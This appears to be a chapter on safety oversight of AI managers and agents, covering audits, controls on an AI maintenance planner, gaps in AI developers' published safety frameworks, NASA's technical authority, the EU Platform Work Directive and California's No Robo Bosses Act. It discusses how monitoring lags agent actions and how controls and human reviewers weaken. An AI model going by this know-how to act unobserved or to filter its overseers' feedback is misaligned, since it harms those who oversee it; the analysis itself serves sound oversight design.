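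Sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 5% of tank permits lack a proper air test, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Auditors can also watch the test, question the technician and notice a danger that no rule mentions. They might discover that everybody tests the air at the top of the tank when the dangerous gas collects at the bottom, which a checker that only reads the permits would miss.

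An automated checker that reviews every case also applies its mistakes to every case. Robodebt applied a wrong idea about averaging income to hundreds of thousands of people, while a compliance officer with the same idea could have harmed only the people whose files she handled. People may also learn how to satisfy an automated checker, as Amazon's warehouse workers learned to make their tracking records look better. It is harder to prepare for a human auditor who arrives at random and asks to see the equipment.

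A company can combine the two by having software check every record while people audit a random sample of the work, including actions the software passed. The sample would rarely reveal the checker's rare misses. In the example, the 9,791 actions that pass include one unsafe action, and an audit of 200 of them would have only about a 2% chance of finding it. To estimate how many unsafe actions the checker misses, the company would also have to submit permits it knows are bad.

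SUBSAFE's audits also cover the people who set the rules. Until 1986 they covered only individual submarines. The programme's leaders then decided that they had become complacent, and began auditing every level, including Navy headquarters, every two years. A typical audit team has 20 to 30 people. About 80% come from other sites in the programme and can take what they learn back to their own work. SUBSAFE has many other controls, so we can't tell from its good safety record how much the audits contribute. But a similar audit of the top level of Robodebt would have examined the averaging rule and the legal advice behind it, as well as the files of people on benefits.

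## Controls placed above and around an AI manager

An audit can reveal an AI manager's mistakes, but somebody also needs the power to correct them. In a safety control structure, the level above has that power. At the chemical plant, the AI maintenance planner is part of what the human maintenance manager controls. Like any other controller, she needs a goal, ways to act, feedback and a process model.

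### What the maintenance manager needs

Her goal includes the safety constraints on the planner, such as keeping a tested relief valve on every vessel. To enforce them, she needs to be able to narrow the planner's powers as well as switch it off. For example, she could take away its power to grant permits but let it keep ordering spare parts. Switching it off stops all maintenance planning, so if that were her only option, she might put up with a planner she half distrusts.

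The manager's process model has to cover the planner as well as the plant. She needs to know which records the planner reads, what it can decide alone and what kinds of mistakes it makes. If a supplier updates the planner, what she has learned about how it behaves may be wrong the next day. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a company replaces the model behind an agent, its monitoring is still set up for the old one.

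She also needs feedback that the planner does not write. If the planner prepares the weekly list of deferred valve tests, the list will omit any test the planner has failed to track. Technicians' job records and the operators' equipment log should reach her directly, and the planner should be able to read these records but not change them.

### Five design measures

The table matches each measure with the failure it addresses. The examples are invented.

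| Measure | Failure it addresses | At the chemical plant | How the measure can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on commands | A wrong goal or process model | Permit software rejects any job that would leave a vessel without a tested relief valve | The valve records are wrong |
| Safety reports that bypass the planner | Missing or filtered feedback | Technicians report leaks to a safety engineer | The engineer has no time to read them |
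| Protected stop-work rights | Workers obeying a bad order because refusal costs them | A refused job stays on hold until a second person has looked at the pump | The planner still counts the delay against the technician |
| A named owner for each rule | Constraints that nobody holds or updates | One engineer is responsible for the waiting time before a pump is opened | She leaves and nobody takes over |
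| Periodic checks of assumptions | A rule or belief that used to be right | Staff compare the planner's figures with measurements twice a year | The plant changes between checks |

A fixed limit works only if the planner can't change or argue with it, so it belongs in separate software, not in the planner's instructions. Rate limits and staged release belong there too. But a fixed limit can go out of date, which is one reason it needs an owner.

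Assumptions are easier to check if somebody writes down each one with a sign that would contradict it. The company that wrongly believed its pump seals lasted five years could have listed any leak in the first three years as that sign. A report of one early leak would then have gone to the person responsible for the inspection interval, who would have had a reason to question the interval.

All five measures take time and money, so a company in a hurry may be tempted to leave them out. Leveson and colleagues describe a simulation of NASA's plan to return people to the Moon. In the simulation, trying to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because rushed work had to be redone. Paying attention to safety early improved both the schedule and the budget. These results come from a model built by advocates of this approach, so they are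 only weak evidence about a chemical plant.

### The published rules of AI developers

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues examined who holds each safety responsibility at companies that develop advanced AI. They used safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other public documents, and current law to describe a generic developer whose AI agents write its code. They then checked whether each control action had somebody to carry it out, and whether that person would get the necessary feedback.

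The description was fairly detailed about technical barriers, such as sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, and lists of commands an agent may run without asking. Carlucci and colleagues could not find out who writes the policies behind these barriers. How strict a barrier is depends on its settings, and reviewers who check one code change at a time may not notice that many small exceptions have weakened it.

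They also found no named owner for reporting incidents, assessing catastrophic risks, or pausing or restricting the agents. The published rules identified someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but no one who could reduce it. If a company really worked this way, staff who saw a problem might lose time finding out who could order the agents paused or restricted.

The generic developer's monitoring runs 30 minutes behind its agents, so an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions before anyone could see the first. If people then needed 20 minutes to agree to stop it, it would take another 120. Quicker meetings would prevent only those 120, so the developer would also need faster monitoring or tighter limits on what the agent can do unobserved to prevent the first 180.

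Controls can also weaken together without anyone making an obvious mistake. Staff under pressure to be productive may grant more exceptions, delete alerts that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same time. If three independent checks each catch 90% of problems, one problem in 1,000 gets past all of them. If each check slips to 70%, 27 in 1,000 do. Someone looking at only one check would see a modest decline and could miss the 27-fold increase in uncaught problems.

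These findings concern public documents, not actual practice. A company may have undisclosed owners and stopping procedures, and Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to show whether controls are weakening anywhere. They suggest that developers share such data with an auditor in confidence and publish only summaries that would not help an attacker. The data would include how long staff take to act on an alert and how many exceptions are in force.

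### How NASA's safety authority could lose its power

An overseer may not stay effective after being appointed. NASA's Independent Technical Authority controlled waivers, which are permissions to depart from the shuttle's technical requirements. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board that investigated the loss of *Columbia*, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

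Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, simulated how the authority might develop over decades. Their equations model how launch pressure, safety staffing, the authority's credibility and other quantities affect each other over time. They ran the simulation 200 times, each time varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction.

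In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although its effectiveness slowly declined as success made safety look like a solved problem. In the others, its effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed. A shortage of staff, money or support could start the collapse, and accidents followed. The accidents brought more resources for safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use them well. Its overwhelmed staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

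Workload was one way the decline reinforced itself. When more incidents arrived, staff first investigated them faster, then less thoroughly. For example, an office that receives 22 incidents a month and can resolve 25 thoroughly keeps up. If its staff hurry and close 30, but 30% of those problems come back, they have resolved only 21 and the backlog grows. Dulac and colleagues saw this possible bottleneck as a reason to spread technical decisions among more people.

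In the simulation, accumulated waivers were a late warning because their number grew large only once risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation was an earlier warning. Another promising indicator was whether the authority could still recruit excellent people, since employees tend to know which jobs have real influence. The company with the AI maintenance planner could track how many of the planner's exceptions are waiting for review and whether good engineers want the job of reviewing them.

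The authority's warrant holders were also not fully independent. They had their own budget and chain of command, but they got much of their information from "trusted agents" who also worked on the projects under review and were under pressure to meet their deadlines. A safety engineer who has her own budget but relies on the AI planner for her briefings would be in a similar position.

The 75% is a share of simulated runs, not an estimate of how likely NASA's reform was to succeed. The researchers based the equations on interviews, accident reports and their own knowledge of NASA, and they acknowledge that the warning signs still needed testing on the real organisation. The simulation is more useful for showing how an oversight body could fail gradually and then suddenly.

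In an earlier simulation by the same team, giving more work to contractors had little effect on risk until NASA could no longer oversee them all, and then risk rose steeply. If delegation to AI follows the same pattern, a company could hand over more decisions every year without visible harm until its overseers can no longer check them all.

The Navy's SUBSAFE programme has avoided such a collapse. Leveson and colleagues note its unusually narrow scope, which covers only keeping water out of the submarine and recovering from flooding. Those aims seldom conflict with the Navy's other goals, because a flooded submarine can't complete its mission. An office overseeing everything an AI manager does would face many more conflicts between safety and other goals.

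### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, turns several of these controls into legal duties for app-based work. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work at customers' request, such as food delivery and ride-hailing services. It would not normally cover a chemical plant or a shop that puts an AI manager in charge of its own staff.

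| Control | What the company must do | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the software | Employ enough trained people with the power to override automated decisions, and not punish them for using it | Everyone who works through the platform |
| Human decision | Have a person make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account | Everyone |
| Explanation and review | Explain automated decisions, give written reasons for the most serious, and answer a request for review within two weeks | Everyone except some business users |
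| Periodic check | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives | Everyone |
| Separate channel | Let workers contact each other and their representatives privately, without monitoring them | Everyone |
| Safety | Assess the risks of accidents, strain and stress, take preventive measures, and put no undue pressure on workers | Only people with an employment relationship |

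A courier who is genuinely self-employed can therefore demand an explanation for a suspended account, but has no claim under the safety article if the app's bonuses push him to ride too fast. The directive tries to reduce the number of people in this position by presuming someone is an employee when the facts show the platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise.

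Breaches of the rules on data, human oversight and review can lead to fines up to the maximum under EU data protection law. Each country sets its own penalties for breaches of the safety article, but the directive requires them to be effective and proportionate.

Some of the time limits suit dismissals better than dangerous orders. Waiting two weeks for a reply about a closed account may be acceptable, though it is hard on someone with no other income. A reply in two weeks doesn't help a courier who has to decide now whether to ride through an ice storm. The courier needs to be able to refuse without losing later work. The directive protects people from retaliation when they complain or use their rights under it. It doesn't create a right to refuse a dangerous job, although it leaves the EU's general workplace safety law in force.

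The two-year check could also lag behind the software. If a company changed its system every four months, it could go through six versions between evaluations. However, two years is the maximum interval, and the company must tell workers in advance about changes that affect their working conditions. Before substantial changes, it must consult their representatives, who can bring in an expert. Larger platforms must pay for the expert.

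A privacy rule may limit what an AI manager can do for safety. The European Union bars these companies from using automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer the state of a worker's health. This could rule out software that judges from a driver's voice whether he is exhausted. The company could still count his hours, a cruder measure that gives it less power over him.

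EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on EUobserver's research. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft law.

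On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported. The Commission can take countries that do not act to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, but this gives a courier no remedy in the meantime. Mondaq's *Did Member States Meet The Deadline?* (2026) explains, in connection with an earlier directive on pay, that workers generally can't sue a private employer under a directive their country has yet to adopt. Most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers therefore could not yet rely on these protections in early December 2026, except where national law already provided them.

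### California's law on firing by software

California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is narrower and covers ordinary employers. It bars them from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use a result that the person finds inaccurate or can't corroborate. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on software (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026).

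That article and TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) give 1 July 2027 as the starting date, although another law-firm summary gives 1 January. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that California's labor commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law, and that legislators removed protections for gig workers from the bill.

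Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", which would have applied even to harmless tools. The vetoed bill also covered job assignments and promotions. The new law requires review only for discipline and dismissal, so an AI manager in California could still set the pace of work or assign a night shift without a person checking the decision. Such orders can injure people directly, whereas dismissals usually harm them in other ways. The law does forbid employers to use automated systems to violate safety law, but that protects workers only where a safety rule already covers the order.

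Employers may also dispute what "primarily" means. An employer could claim that an AI's recommendation was only one of several factors and skip the corroboration. That claim would be hard to check unless the employer kept a record of what the manager had read before deciding.

### Reviewers who depend on the AI's account

A person who approves an AI's decision may add little protection against mistakes. For example, an AI manager might recommend dismissing a technician for skipping 12 pressure tests. Its summary is clear, quotes the right policy and matches the computer records, but the technician did the tests with an old gauge that doesn't send readings to the computer. Even a conscientious reviewer would have no reason to object if she read only the summary.

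The share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer catches can be written as

va + (1 − v)uw.

Here v is the share of wrong recommendations whose error is visible in the AI's own account, and a is the chance that the reviewer notices that error. For the other wrong recommendations, u is the chance that she consults other evidence, and w is the chance that this evidence reveals the error. The table uses invented values of 20% for v, 90% for a and 80% for w.

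| What the reviewer does | Other evidence consulted (u) | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the AI's account | 0 | 18% |
| Also checks other evidence in one case in ten | 10% | 24% |
| Also checks other evidence every time | 100% | 82% |

Reading the account more carefully can raise the first figure to 20% at most. To do better, the reviewer needs other evidence and the time to use it. A manager with 60 cases to review in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, too little time to find a witness and hear what happened.

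The AI's explanation may also influence how the reviewer sees the evidence. Carlucci and colleagues argue that someone who reads an agent's reasons before or alongside its code will tend to look for confirmation of those reasons, even without time pressure. They infer this from how the review process works and did not test it. The explanation can still help reviewers find the relevant records quickly, so a sensible compromise is for them to form a view from the records first and then read the explanation.

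The European Union requires reviewers with competence, training and authority but does not specify what evidence they must examine, while California requires corroboration. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software analyses time cards and reports that an employee is chronically absent, but a reviewer finds in the employee's file that he was on protected leave. The reviewer has real control because he has information that contradicts the software and the power to stop the dismissal.

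However, the California law also lets a reviewer corroborate the decision from the data behind the AI's output. That would expose a mistake in the AI's reasoning, but not a mistake in the data. The technician's pressure tests would be missing from the original records as well as the summary. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to talk to him or look at the gauge. In the dismissal at Andon Market, people reviewed Luna's recommendation, but they had also supplied the statement about earlier warnings that the recommendation relied on.

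A company could test its reviewers as it would a compliance checker, by planting cases with known errors among sound ones. The rate at which reviewers overrule the AI doesn't show how well they review, because if they overrule it in 1% of cases, the AI may be very accurate or they may be approving whatever it sends. The company could use the same planted cases to test the order of review, with a random half of the reviewers seeing the AI's account first and the rest starting with the records. If those who saw the account first missed many more errors, the company should have everyone start with the records.

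Some of the planted errors should be in the records, so that only a phone call or a visit could reveal them. If reviewers rarely catch these, the AI is in effect making the decision whenever its data are wrong. The company should then narrow the AI's powers or give the reviewers fewer cases and better access to the people involved.
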